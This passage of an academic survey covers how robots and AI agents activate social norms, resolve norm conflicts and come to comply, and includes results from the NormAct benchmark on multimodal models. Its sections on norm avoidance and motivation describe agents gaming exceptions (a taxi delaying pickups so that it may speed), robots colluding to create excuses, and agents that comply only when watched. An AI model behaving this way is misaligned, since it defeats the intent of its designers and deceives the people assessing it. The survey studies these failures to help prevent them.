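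However, finding the ten relevant norms also takes work. Many norms depend on relations rather than objects, for example whether a cup belongs to somebody else or whether a person standing near a counter is in a queue. A scene with 30 people and objects contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and some relations become apparent only over time. Malle and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid examining every relation.

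Attention is one way to limit which relations a robot checks. The robot's current goal can guide its attention, so a robot heading to the counter looks for a queue and ignores who owns the umbrellas. It can then run a short visual routine to test one relation, such as whether the people are standing in line.

Designers can also limit where the robot works. A robot that only clears tables in a cafeteria will encounter few contexts, and its designers can give it a list of reliable signs for each. Our library robot could identify the reading room by the number on its door, which is much easier than recognising reading rooms in general.

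The most interesting suggestion is to let active norms and guesses about the context constrain each other. A few obvious features activate some norms, which suggest a context. The robot then looks for the other features and norms it would expect in that context. In the café, the robot tentatively guesses that it is in a library, so it expects people to be speaking quietly. It listens and hears ordinary conversation. If the chance of hearing this is 0.1 in a library and 0.9 in a café, the probability of "library" falls from 0.67 to 0.18, and the robot drops the rule about quiet before enforcing it.

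With this method, a robot that looks only for features that fit its first guess will tend to find them, so it should choose observations that could prove the guess wrong. It should also keep looking for hazards, however confident it is about the room.

### What NormAct found

In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that artificial agents were incapable of sophisticated scene understanding, and that recognising the relations that define a context was "currently out of reach". Large language models that accept pictures can now identify people, objects and many of the relations between them, and can plan actions around them. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models also act on the norms a scene calls for when nobody mentions those norms.

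The test has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the agent receives an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road, and a first-person picture. A second version of the picture labels the objects with numbers. The agent then chooses from a fixed list of actions and can revise its plan up to twice after seeing the results. The agent can achieve every goal with or without breaking a norm. For example, it can reach the bin by crossing anywhere or by using the crossing. A program scores what the agent does and ignores its stated reasons, but in four of the tasks a language model helps judge what the agent says.

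The researchers ran every scene under three matched conditions, changing only the text that came with the goal. The goal appeared alone, with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", or with the rule itself. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, with these average results:

| Text added to the goal | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
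| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a reminder, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, and in 779 of the 1,650 trials they reached it while breaking the norm. The broad reminder is the most informative condition for activation because it doesn't state the rule. A model that does better with this reminder must already have had some relevant knowledge that it had failed to use.

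Compliance varied widely between tasks. When another person was in the way of a toy the agent was trying to get, the broad reminder raised compliance from 38% to 90%. For washing a dish after eating from it, compliance was 0% both without a reminder and with the broad one, and 42.7% with the rule. For returning a mop after cleaning the floor, compliance was also 0% without a reminder. In both tasks, the norm applies after the agent has done what it was asked to do, and an episode ends as soon as the model judges its task complete, so some of these failures may come from stopping too early. Stopping early can't explain all the failures, because compliance was also only 0.7% for staying out of someone's bedroom while looking for a ball.

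Zhao and colleagues used a separate classifier to assign each failed trial one main cause. Without a reminder, the models failed to identify the norm in 47.3% of all trials. Misreading the scene and failing to act on a norm they had recognised together accounted for about 26%. The models' main difficulty was therefore noticing which of the things they saw mattered.

A further comparison, using only Gemini 3 Pro, supports the same conclusion. The model followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes without help. Giving it five general norms from a database of more than 150,000 raised the rate only to 24.5%, whereas a short description of the relevant facts raised the rate to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it achieved when told the rule.

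This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A person wrote the descriptions and so had already chosen which facts to mention, which is most of what activating a norm involves. Some descriptions also come close to stating the norm. For example, the bedroom description includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the poor result may be due more to a poor search than to general norms being useless.

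The researchers also trained a small model, with 2 billion parameters, to write a hint about the relevant norm from the picture and the goal. Its hints identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2%. When the small model saw only the goal, compliance fell to 36.7%, so the picture helped. A library robot could use a similar model to give its planner hints about norms. But with these hints, Gemini both complied and reached the goal in 94% of the scenes about giving way and only 16% of those about private rooms.

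The scenes are short and synthetic, and the norms aren't universal. Newer models have replaced the three tested and may do better. Even so, the results show that a model can interpret a scene well enough to complete a task in it and still miss the norm.

Activating the norm also exposed the models' difficulty in satisfying both the norm and the goal. As the instructions became more explicit, failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but failures in which the model sacrificed either the goal or the norm to the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. In one task, the agent is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Telling the models not to interrupt raised their compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they both complied and asked somebody fell from 56.0% to 42.7%; in half of the trials with this instruction, they complied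 but asked nobody.

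## Deciding when norms conflict or have exceptions

Even with the right norms active, the library robot may be unable to satisfy them all. Malle and colleagues describe a norm conflict as a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. Suppose a shelf is leaning over a reader at the far end of the silent reading room, and the reader is facing away from the robot's screen. Shouting would break the norm about quiet, but walking over to whisper would leave the reader unwarned in the meantime.

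Exceptions are a different problem from conflicts between norms. Suppose the library bans phone calls in the entrance hall but lets people call an ambulance. When a visitor makes an emergency call, the ban is active but the emergency cancels it. In Alcaraz's terms, the exception "defeats" the norm, so the caller neither complies with the ban nor violates it.

A designer can often treat the same case as either a conflict between norms or an exception to one. Suppose a robot shouts in a quiet room to warn people of danger. If the norm about quiet conflicts with a norm about warning people, the robot has broken a norm for a good reason and may owe the people in the room an apology. If danger is an exception to the norm about quiet, the robot has nothing to apologise for. Counting the shout as a violation also gives the robot a reason to look for a quieter way to warn people next time, which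 it wouldn't have if the shout fell under an exception.

A robot can't use standard deontic logic to choose between conflicting obligations. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) point out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that two incompatible obligations lead to "normative explosion", in which everything becomes obligatory. A robot with a duty to be quiet and a duty to shout could prove that it ought to do something unrelated, such as throw away atlases.

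### Ranking kinds of motive

One early method ranks whole categories of motive. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, designed an agent with separate sets of rules for its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each rule has the form "if this, then that". The agent gradually builds a list of statements, which will determine what it plans to do:

1. It starts the list with what it observes.
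2. It applies its belief rules until they add nothing new.
3. It applies one rule from the next category in its ranking, then returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences.
4. When that category has nothing more to add, it moves on to the next one.

A rule applies only if its condition is on the list and its conclusion doesn't contradict anything there. Earlier rules can therefore block later ones, which is how the ranking settles conflicts.

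Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. They call an agent social if it ranks obligations above desires, and selfish if it ranks desires above obligations. In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, must not spend too much on the trip, and wants a good hotel. It then learns that a secretary has booked an expensive flight. If the agent ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires (BIOD), it takes a cheap hotel. If it ranks desires above obligations (BIDO), it takes the good one.

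The position of intentions matters too. Suppose the library robot intends to finish its rounds when a visitor asks it a question. A BOID robot stops to answer, but a BIOD robot carries on, because its earlier plan outranks the new obligation to answer. Both count as social, so a social agent may still fail to meet an obligation.

In the leaning shelf example, keeping quiet and giving a warning are both obligations, so the order of the four letters doesn't determine which one the agent should follow. The designer can give every rule its own priority, or let the agent build several consistent lists and select one. Broersen and colleagues offer six ways to select a list, including choosing at random, and acknowledge that all have drawbacks.

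Building complete lists does have one clear benefit, which they illustrate with an agent called Al. He has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, but he can't do both, and he must tell Bob if he isn't going to help. The duty to tell Bob arises only once Al decides not to help him, but it should affect that decision, since leaving Bob uninformed might do more harm than leaving the task undone. An agent that considered only the two conflicting promises would miss this.

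### Weighing violations over time

Kasenberg and Scheutz choose between obligations by giving each one a numerical weight. They write norms in linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some later step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The norm about quiet becomes

G(in-library → quiet)

A program converts each formula into a small state machine that tracks whether the agent's behaviour still satisfies it, and runs these machines alongside a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm of weight w at step t adds a penalty of γᵗw, where γ is the discount factor. The planner searches for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

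Being able to suspend a norm lets an agent plan when norms conflict. If it had to try to satisfy every norm, all its plans would have zero chance of success, and the planner couldn't tell good plans from bad ones.

For the shelf, suppose the robot receives a penalty of 2 for each step of noise and 10 for each step in which the reader remains unwarned (these weights are invented). Shouting once takes one step, for a penalty of 2. Walking over in silence takes three steps, for a penalty of 30, or about 29.7 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the robot shouts. If the robot puts the chance that the shelf will fall at p, the expected penalty for walking is 30p, and it shouts only if p is above 1 in 15.

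Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't let people get hurt (40,000). In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and a person in the next room has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

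In another scenario the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is a 0.8 chance that they will still be talking. The robot interrupts the call and then leaves the glass where it is for good, at a cost of

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot protects both the person and itself. Nearly all of the total comes from leaving the floor dirty forever, and that figure depends on the discount factor. Raising γ slightly, to 0.995, would increase the figure for the permanent mess from 100 to 200 and bring the total to about 204, so the robot would damage itself to clean the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether later wrongs should count for less.

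The method also becomes slower as norms are added. Three norms give eight combinations of "keep" and "suspend" at each step, and twenty give more than a million. Planning with only the active norms would help. The planner also needs the transition probabilities, which a robot among people seldom has. Neufeld (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adds that the method does not cover permissions or duties that arise after a violation. The library robot could choose to shout, for example, but it would need another rule to make it apologise afterwards.

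### Reasons that cancel and restore a norm

Weights don't help a robot decide whether an exception applies. For that, researchers have turned to formal argumentation, which represents a debate as a set of arguments and records which ones attack which. Suppose a visitor in the reading room asks the robot a question:

- **N:** The robot must be quiet here.
- **A:** The visitor can't read the screen, so the robot may speak. (A attacks N.)
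- **B:** They could talk in the entrance hall, a few steps away. (B attacks A.)

A standard procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. Nothing attacks B, so the robot accepts it and rejects A. N then has no surviving attacker, so the norm about quiet applies again. If the visitor cannot walk to the hall, that fact attacks B. A then survives, and the robot may speak. When two arguments attack each other and no other accepted argument attacks either one, the procedure accepts neither, and the designer must supply another way to decide.

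Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, use argumentation to combine the views of several parties with a stake in a machine's behaviour. Their system, Jiminy, represents each party with an adviser, or "avatar", inside the machine. In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and must decide whether to do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The parents' adviser argues that the home should alert them but not the police. The manufacturer's adviser also opposes alerting the police, to protect customers' privacy. The adviser for the law argues that the home should alert the police. The teenager's argument is that smoking for a medical purpose isn't illegal, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats it.

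Two consistent positions remain, for and against calling the police. Jiminy compares the values behind them, using an order that puts legality first and health last. Under one rule for comparing sets of values, the home calls the police because legality outranks every value on the other side. Under another rule, the positions tie because both sets include health, the lowest value. The debate removes a bad argument and makes the disagreement explicit, but the outcome depends on the comparison rule and the order of values, which Liao and colleagues assume has already been supplied.

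Jiminy's designers reject both a simple majority vote and a rule that the law always wins. Alcaraz gives a good reason to prefer debate to voting: one party may know something that would change the others' minds. A later version of Jiminy first checks whether the arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the parties' norms in case their joint knowledge does. If that also fails, it applies rules about which party takes precedence in that context.

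Jiminy decides what is permissible before the machine acts, so it doesn't learn from what happens next. It might approve an action that breaks no norm now but makes a violation unavoidable later.

### Advisers and a judge in π-NoCCHIO

Alcaraz's own architecture, π-NoCCHIO, tries to fix this by moving the debate into training. After each action, a component called the judge examines the result:

1. It extracts simple facts from the situation, such as "on the road" and "speed 0".
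2. Each adviser turns these facts into arguments about whether a given norm applies.
3. The judge combines the arguments and works out which survive. A ranking of the advisers can break a deadlock. If the deadlock persists, the judge treats the norm as not in force.
4. If the norm survives and the agent hasn't complied with it, the judge reports a violation.

The agent learns from these reports to predict how many violations each action will eventually lead to, and it separately learns how much task reward to expect. To choose an action, it keeps only those with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

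Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi trying to pick up a nearby customer. The law forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's adviser argues that taxis are an exception, but the police adviser replies that there is a parking space nearby, so the ban applies again.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the space at 30 kph | 40 | 0 |
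| Drive to the space at 50 kph | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the space at 70 kph | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the space at 50 kph. An agent that merely subtracted a penalty of 30 for each violation would stop on the road, since 100 − 30 is more than 60.

The designer can remove the advisers after training. The taxi then doesn't have to run their debate while driving, and the company doesn't have to store its private reasoning in every car. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the advisers to find out which norms had applied.

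Alcaraz tested the architecture on a taxi in a 10-by-10 grid, with two advisers and norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In a second version, where waiting cost no points until a passenger was on board, it earned the maximum of 140.5, also without a violation. In a third, the taxi adapted when an operator reimposed the speed limit at random. In a fourth, an agent that could tolerate a single violation cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict agent.

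These results show that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but only in a small world where the program supplies the relevant facts. The evaluation compared two variants of π-NoCCHIO only with each other. More broadly, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) reports that the promising methods for teaching norms by reinforcement learning tend to suit environments with modest numbers of states. It adapts one such method to deep neural networks.

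### Creating one's own exception

The taxi got a perfect score in the second test by exploiting an exception to the norm against speeding. It was allowed to speed when it was running late, and it counted as late if it had a passenger in the evening. It therefore waited until evening to collect anyone, then drove fast. This broke no norm, but nobody who wrote that exception would have wanted it.

Alcaraz calls this kind of gaming "norm avoidance". *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to reduce it. People game norms too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose in many countries, partly because walking a dog was a permitted reason to go outside. But someone who had wanted a dog anyway did nothing questionable by walking it.

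The definition in Alcaraz tries to separate these cases. An agent avoids a norm if it fails to comply with a defeated norm and has neither of two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm while properly pursuing one of its goals, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal that would have left the norm in force.

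Suppose a library robot may speak aloud only to visitors who can't see its screen. Speaking is quicker than displaying text, so the robot learns to approach people from behind, where they can't see the screen. The exception doesn't cover this. It would cover speaking to a blind visitor, and it might cover speaking to a visitor the robot had to stand behind to put books back on a shelf.

To apply the definition, a program must decide whether the agent caused the exception. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. A program can apply this test without knowing the agent's intentions. However, an agent can then be responsible for an exception it created for a good reason, so the program needs some way to recognise the second excuse.

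Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each of which adds criteria to the agent's ranking. The test consisted of six small cases, and the table shows how many each method got right:

| Method | What the agent puts first, in order | Correct | Designer must label goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 | No |
| Lex | Fewest violations; compliance with norms it defeated itself; reward | 4 of 6 | No |
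| Lex-C | As Lex, but with goals reached and general compliance before reward | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but accepting the second excuse | 6 of 6 | Yes |

Lex fails when an obstacle blocks the road. The obstacle suspends the ban on driving on the pavement, and the car isn't responsible for the obstacle, so Lex uses the pavement even though there is a longer legal route, which Lex-C takes.

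Lex-C fails in a case about energy. A household may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best amount from a shared local supply. One household takes less so that its neighbours can have some, which is a goal in its own right. Under Lex-C, the household then does not buy from the grid, as if it had taken less only to gain permission to buy. Under Lex-O, it both shares and buys. Alcaraz thinks the Lex-O result is correct but recommends Lex-C to designers who disagree.

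The remedies have drawbacks. In another example, a tram is allowed to speed only when it is late, so a reward-seeking tram makes itself late by waiting at a stop for more passengers, then speeds. All three remedies make it leave on time with fewer passengers. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label every goal, which could be a lot of work outside a toy problem.

Alcaraz built the six cases from the same factors as the definition, so Lex-O's perfect score shows that it implements the definition, at least where the outcome of every action is certain. It doesn't show that Lex-O would detect loopholes a designer hasn't thought of. The remedies also don't address collusion. One library robot could block a corridor to give another an excuse to cut through the reading room, and neither would have defeated its own norm.

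### Weighing or strict ranking

With the weights above, the library robot walks over in silence if it estimates a 5% chance that the shelf will fall, because the expected penalty for silence is 1.5 and the penalty for shouting is 2. Most librarians would surely want it to shout. Raising the weight on warnings from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold for shouting to a 1 in 150 chance, but the robot still accepts some risk of injury for the sake of quiet.

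Strict ranking has the opposite fault. If preventing injury always comes first, even a one-in-a-million chance of injury outweighs any amount of noise. Every shelf has some chance of falling, so the robot might shout warnings constantly. And if quiet ranks above answering questions, the robot would leave a hundred visitors without an answer to avoid speaking once.

Weighing norms against task reward is riskier than weighing them against one another. Alcaraz points out that if the possible reward has no upper limit, no fixed penalty can guarantee that an agent won't find a violation worthwhile. Ranking norms above reward prevents this, but it doesn't settle conflicts between norms. The simplest version of π-NoCCHIO counts all violations equally, so if the walk to the reader took only one step, silence and shouting would each count as one violation, and the robot would choose whichever earned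 more task reward. Alcaraz notes that a designer could weight or rank the norms.

Strict ranking also handles learned estimates badly. Suppose two actions are equally compliant, but imperfect training has left their scores at 0.999 and 0.998. The agent discards the second action, however much more reward it offers. Alcaraz's tolerant agent avoids this by keeping every action that scores within a set margin of the best, but a margin that is too wide also permits real violations, as in the shortcut across the pavement.

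Penalties can work like a ranking of norms if they are the right size. An earlier method called normative restraining bolts punished violations during training, but its designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes an improved version that takes a ranking of the norms and calculates penalties large enough to enforce it. In one test, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It entered a dangerous area once, because there was no other way out of its starting position. It did not enter another, although doing so would have earned more reward. The method can also attach a separate penalty to a duty that arises after a violation, such as apologising for shouting.

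An agent may be able to rank its norms by the levels of demand in its norm store, because those levels give an order. Weighing norms also requires ratios, and the levels don't specify how many minutes of noise are as bad as one missed warning.

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining the two methods by sorting norms into priority classes and using weights only within a class, although their vacuum robot relied on weights alone. For the library, this seems better than either method by itself. Preventing injury would be the top class, counting only hazards that reach a minimum probability. In the class below, the robot would weigh quiet against answering questions. If shelves were leaning over two readers at once, both warnings would be in the top class, and the robot would have to weigh one against the other.

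## Turning an active norm into motivation to comply

After the library robot has worked out which norm applies, that norm can still conflict with the robot's other goals. Suppose the robot is late on its rounds and could save time by driving through the silent reading room on its noisy wheels. It has activated the rule about quiet and found no exception. Whether it takes the shortcut depends on how its designer connected norms to choices.

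An agent can know a rule without being motivated to follow it. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, Kelly gives the example of a basketball fan who knows the whole rule book but never plays. People and machines can similarly lack motivation to follow rules that do apply to them.

Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, use "comply" more loosely than Malle and colleagues do, to mean doing what a norm prescribes, whatever the reason. This looser sense makes it easier to compare the reasons for complying.

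### One choice and four motives

Suppose the shortcut gains the robot 4 points, and there is a 0.1 chance that somebody notices and objects, which would lose it 20 points. The expected loss from a sanction is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, so a robot that complies only to avoid sanctions takes the shortcut. To deter it, the library would have to raise the chance of detection above 0.2 or the penalty above 40 points.

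The designer could instead make the robot treat a violation as bad in itself, by subtracting a fixed weight w whenever it breaks the norm. If p is the chance of detection, S the cost of the sanction and g the gain from the violation, the robot complies when

pS + w > g

| Intrinsic weight w | Chance of detection 0.1 | Detection impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cost 2, takes the shortcut | cost 0, takes the shortcut |
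| 3 | cost 5, complies | cost 3, takes the shortcut |
| 5 | cost 7, complies | cost 5, complies |

The robots with weights of 3 and 5 behave identically as long as somebody might notice. An assessor who tests them only under supervision would give both the same mark, although the robot with a weight of 3 will drive through the reading room at night. A weight of 5 doesn't guarantee compliance either, since a shortcut worth 8 points would lead that robot to break the norm even during the day.

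Another drawback of a fixed weight is that it still affects the robot's choices after everyone else has stopped caring about quiet. The designer could instead make the weight count only while the robot believes that enough visitors keep quiet and expect others to do so. The robot may also act without comparing its options, going the long way round out of habit because it has done so several hundred times.

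Morris and Cushman offer a way to organise these possibilities. They place theories of compliance within reinforcement learning and ask which variable in a decision a norm alters. With the Markov decision process as the model, the four motives differ as follows:

| Motive | What the norm alters | What would end compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment | The probabilities of what happens after a violation | A lower chance of detection |
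| Value placed on compliance | The reward for the violation itself | A large enough gain |
| Conditional preference | The reward, but only in states where others comply and expect compliance | Evidence that others have stopped |
| Habit | A stored value for the action, which the robot no longer recalculates | New experience, or a deliberate override |

The last column suggests tests. Turning off the cameras distinguishes fear from the other motives. Suddenly raising the value of the shortcut from 4 points to 40 distinguishes a weight of 5 from a habit. The robot with the weight will take the shortcut at once, while the robot with the habit will probably keep going the long way round for a while. Westra and Andrews, as pluralists, would presumably expect people to have all four motives. Pattern completion, which Leibo and colleagues propose as an alternative to reward, doesn't fit neatly into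 any row.

### Bicchieri's conditional preference

Bicchieri's account is the best-known version of the conditional motive. In *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) say that a social norm exists when people know that a rule applies to their situation and prefer to follow it on condition that they expect enough others to follow it and to think that they should follow it too. The group follows the norm if its members have these expectations and are right.

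When the conditions hold, Bicchieri proposes that person i's utility is

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ × max max { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }

Here s is what everyone does, πᵢ(s) is i's material payoff, and j is whoever breaks the norm, who may be i or somebody else. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is the action the norm prescribes for j, given what the others do. The expression in curly brackets is the amount another person, m, loses because j broke the norm. The two maxima give the largest such loss across the situations in which the norm applies to j and across all people other than j. The number kᵢ ≥ 0 measures how sensitive i is to the norm.

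Suppose two readers share a table, and each can stay quiet or take a phone call. One reader's payoffs are:

| | The other stays quiet | The other takes a call |
|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet | 6 | 1 |
| Take a call | 8 | 3 |

Two selfish readers each take the call whatever the other does, so both get 3 when they could have had 6 by staying quiet. Suppose there is also a norm of staying quiet if the other reader does, which doesn't apply to someone whose neighbour is already on the phone. A reader who calls beside a quiet neighbour reduces the neighbour's payoff from 6 to 1, so the caller's utility is 8 − 5k. This is less than the 6 from staying quiet if k is above 0.4.

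If the neighbour is already talking, the norm doesn't apply, and calling is still the better choice. So each reader wants to do what the other does. The norm has turned a temptation to cheat into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one where both are quiet and one where both talk. This explains how the same people can follow a norm in one library and ignore it in another.

The formula has no term for beliefs, although it applies only when they satisfy Bicchieri's conditions. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a later version, from 2015, in which the norm affects a person's utility only if they believe that everyone else will follow some rule. This version also adds up everyone else's losses, relative to what each of them expected to get, and treats the total as a negative emotion that the person anticipates.

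In both versions, the size of the penalty depends on other people's material losses. If the robot drives through an empty reading room, nobody loses anything, so the penalty under the original formula is zero however large k is. But people have many norms about dress, ritual and manners that can be broken without causing anyone a material loss.

In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis make a broader objection of this kind. They accept that Bicchieri's account explains the norms it is about, but think it covers too few to be a complete theory. It counts a pattern of behaviour as a social norm only when a particular cluster of beliefs and conditional preferences sustains it. Kelly and Davis want a theory that also covers norms of logic, language, religion, aesthetics and etiquette. Like Sripada and Stich, they think that anyone who has fully acquired a norm is intrinsically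 motivated to follow it. That motive can be strong enough to lead to martyrdom, which a desire to fit in seems unlikely to explain.

Bicchieri could reply that she never meant her account to cover moral rules, which she separates from social norms. The dispute is largely about scope, and Kelly and Davis consider the two approaches mostly compatible. A designer can use both. The library robot should probably stop whispering if everybody else is talking, but it should warn a reader about a falling shelf even if nobody else would.

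Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, give every outcome a normative value, which is lower the more dissatisfied people are with that outcome compared with what they could have had. Suppose a person's dissatisfaction is the sum of their shortfalls against every outcome they would have liked better. For the two readers, their combined dissatisfaction is then 4 if both stay quiet, 14 if only one calls and 16 if both do. Staying quiet still has a slightly higher normative value than calling when the neighbour is on the phone, so this motive to comply, unlike Bicchieri's, persists when the other person defects.

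A different model, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso attribute to Benjamin and colleagues (2010), derives the motive from a person's identity. The person chooses a weighted average of what they would privately like to do and what their social category prescribes. If the robot's preferred volume is 60 decibels, the prescribed volume for library staff is 40, and the prescription has a weight of 0.8, the robot speaks at 44. This kind of compromise is sensible for loudness but would be a poor way to follow a norm against theft.

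### Prediction error and habit

These utility functions describe an agent's motives but not how it came to have them. Colombo (2013), in *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, suggests that people learn to comply through general-purpose processes in the brain that reduce prediction error, the difference between what someone expects and what happens. There are three kinds of error:

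- Sensory error is the difference between the sights and sounds a person expects and those they receive. By reducing it, the brain forms beliefs about the social situation, including what other people are thinking.
- Reward error is the difference between the reward a person expects and the one they get.
- State error is the difference between the situation a person expects to be in next and the one they find themselves in.

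A simple learning rule shows how reward errors could produce compliance. After each action, the robot updates its estimate of the action's value to 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the reward it received. Suppose it initially values a spoken answer at 5 points, but each one now brings an 8-point sanction, for a net reward of −3. The first error is −8, and the estimate falls to 4.2. After ten sanctions the estimate drops below zero, and the robot stops speaking because silence has a reward of zero.

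From then on the robot has no errors to learn from, because it updates its estimate only when it speaks. If the library abolishes the rule the next day, the robot will stay silent unless it sometimes tries speaking again. Morris and Cushman identify this type of learning with habit. An assessor could easily mistake the robot's silence for a principled commitment to quiet, since it complies when nobody is watching and no longer expects anything in return.

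Colombo also explains that norms reduce uncertainty about how others will behave, which makes planning easier. They also reduce the need to guess what others expect. A person who tried to infer what somebody else expects them to expect, and so on, would never finish. Colombo cites evidence that people in strategic games reason through about 1.5 such levels on average. Familiar cues, such as being in a church, can replace much of this reasoning.

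Colombo calls the proposal a hypothesis. The part about uncertainty can't explain compliance by itself, because a visitor who takes a noisy phone call in the reading room every day at noon is entirely predictable but breaks the norm every time. The proposal also needs the reward errors to explain why the visitor would care about the objections. Colombo accepts that people could learn irrational or immoral norms by the same processes. That seems true, and it is a reason for designers to be careful about whom a robot learns from.

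### A driver that hears a siren

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, combines prediction and motivation. An active inference agent represents its preferences as probabilities, so it most expects to observe the outcomes it likes best. It chooses plans with low "expected free energy", which has two parts, risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far a plan's likely outcomes differ from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how poorly the agent could infer the true situation from its observations.

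Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, use the theory to model how a self-driving car responds to traffic law. They consider whether a law might influence a choice by changing what people prefer, what they believe will follow from an action, or which of their existing preferences apply in the present context. In Morris and Cushman's terms, these are changes to rewards, transition probabilities and states. Constant and colleagues choose the third option, partly because it seems implausible that people's preferences change as soon as a legislature passes a law.

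Their simulated car is in the left lane and can stay there or cross to the right. A full line means that it should stay, and a dashed line means that it may cross. A siren suggests that an emergency vehicle needs to pass, which permits the car to cross even a full line. The car mildly prefers to reach the right lane in normal conditions and strongly prefers it in an emergency. It always dislikes being honked at, which happens when it crosses a full line. Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions, each with ten time steps:

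| Line | Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Stayed in its lane |
| Full | Yes | Crossed, despite the honking |
| Dashed | No | Crossed, with low confidence |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed, with growing confidence |
| Full, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed |
| Full, then dashed | Yes | Crossed the full line quickly |
| Full, then dashed | Begins partway through | Crossed after waiting slightly longer |

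The car initially assigns a 12.5% probability to an emergency. Its model gives an 87.5% chance of hearing a siren in an emergency and a 12.5% chance otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the first siren raises the probability of an emergency to 50%. The car's early uncertainty therefore leaves it ready to revise its estimate, which Constant and colleagues regard as a useful kind of vigilance.

The simulation shows that an agent can switch between sets of preferences when the context changes, but it tells us less about why an agent would obey a norm. The car stays behind a full line only because it dislikes honking, a sanction it expects every time. If it believed that the road was empty and nobody could honk, nothing would counter its mild preference for the right lane. The simulation therefore explains compliance with the norm about the line in the same way as the expected-punishment account, using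 a new notation.

The researchers built the model for this one task and chose the car's preferences and beliefs to illustrate the approach. They suggest that a car could learn its preferences from how people drive locally. Such a car might also learn to ignore some laws that local drivers ignore, just as pedestrians in some countries ignore red lights.

### Internalisation in simulated agents

Neumann has criticised many agent architectures for leaving out internalisation, the process by which an agent that follows a norm for fear of sanctions comes to follow it for its own sake. The criticism fits some of the best-known designs. The designer of a BOID agent fixes the rank of obligations in advance, and the designers of the vacuum-cleaning robot fixed the weight of each norm, so neither agent can internalise a norm through experience.

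EMIL-A is an architecture for simulating how norms emerge and spread. Its agents recognise norms and decide whether to obey them. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization*, extended it into EMIL-I-A, whose agents can also internalise a norm and later abandon it. Such an agent starts by believing that there is a norm, that the norm applies to the agent, and that people enforce it. At this stage the agent weighs the advantages and disadvantages of complying, and breaks the norm if it thinks punishment is unlikely enough.

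The agent also keeps a running measure of the norm's salience, which is how prominent and active the norm seems to be in its group. Salience ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on what the agent and its neighbours do:

| What the agent registers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Its own compliance or violation | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Compliance by neighbours | +0.33 |
| Violations that nobody punishes | −0.66 |
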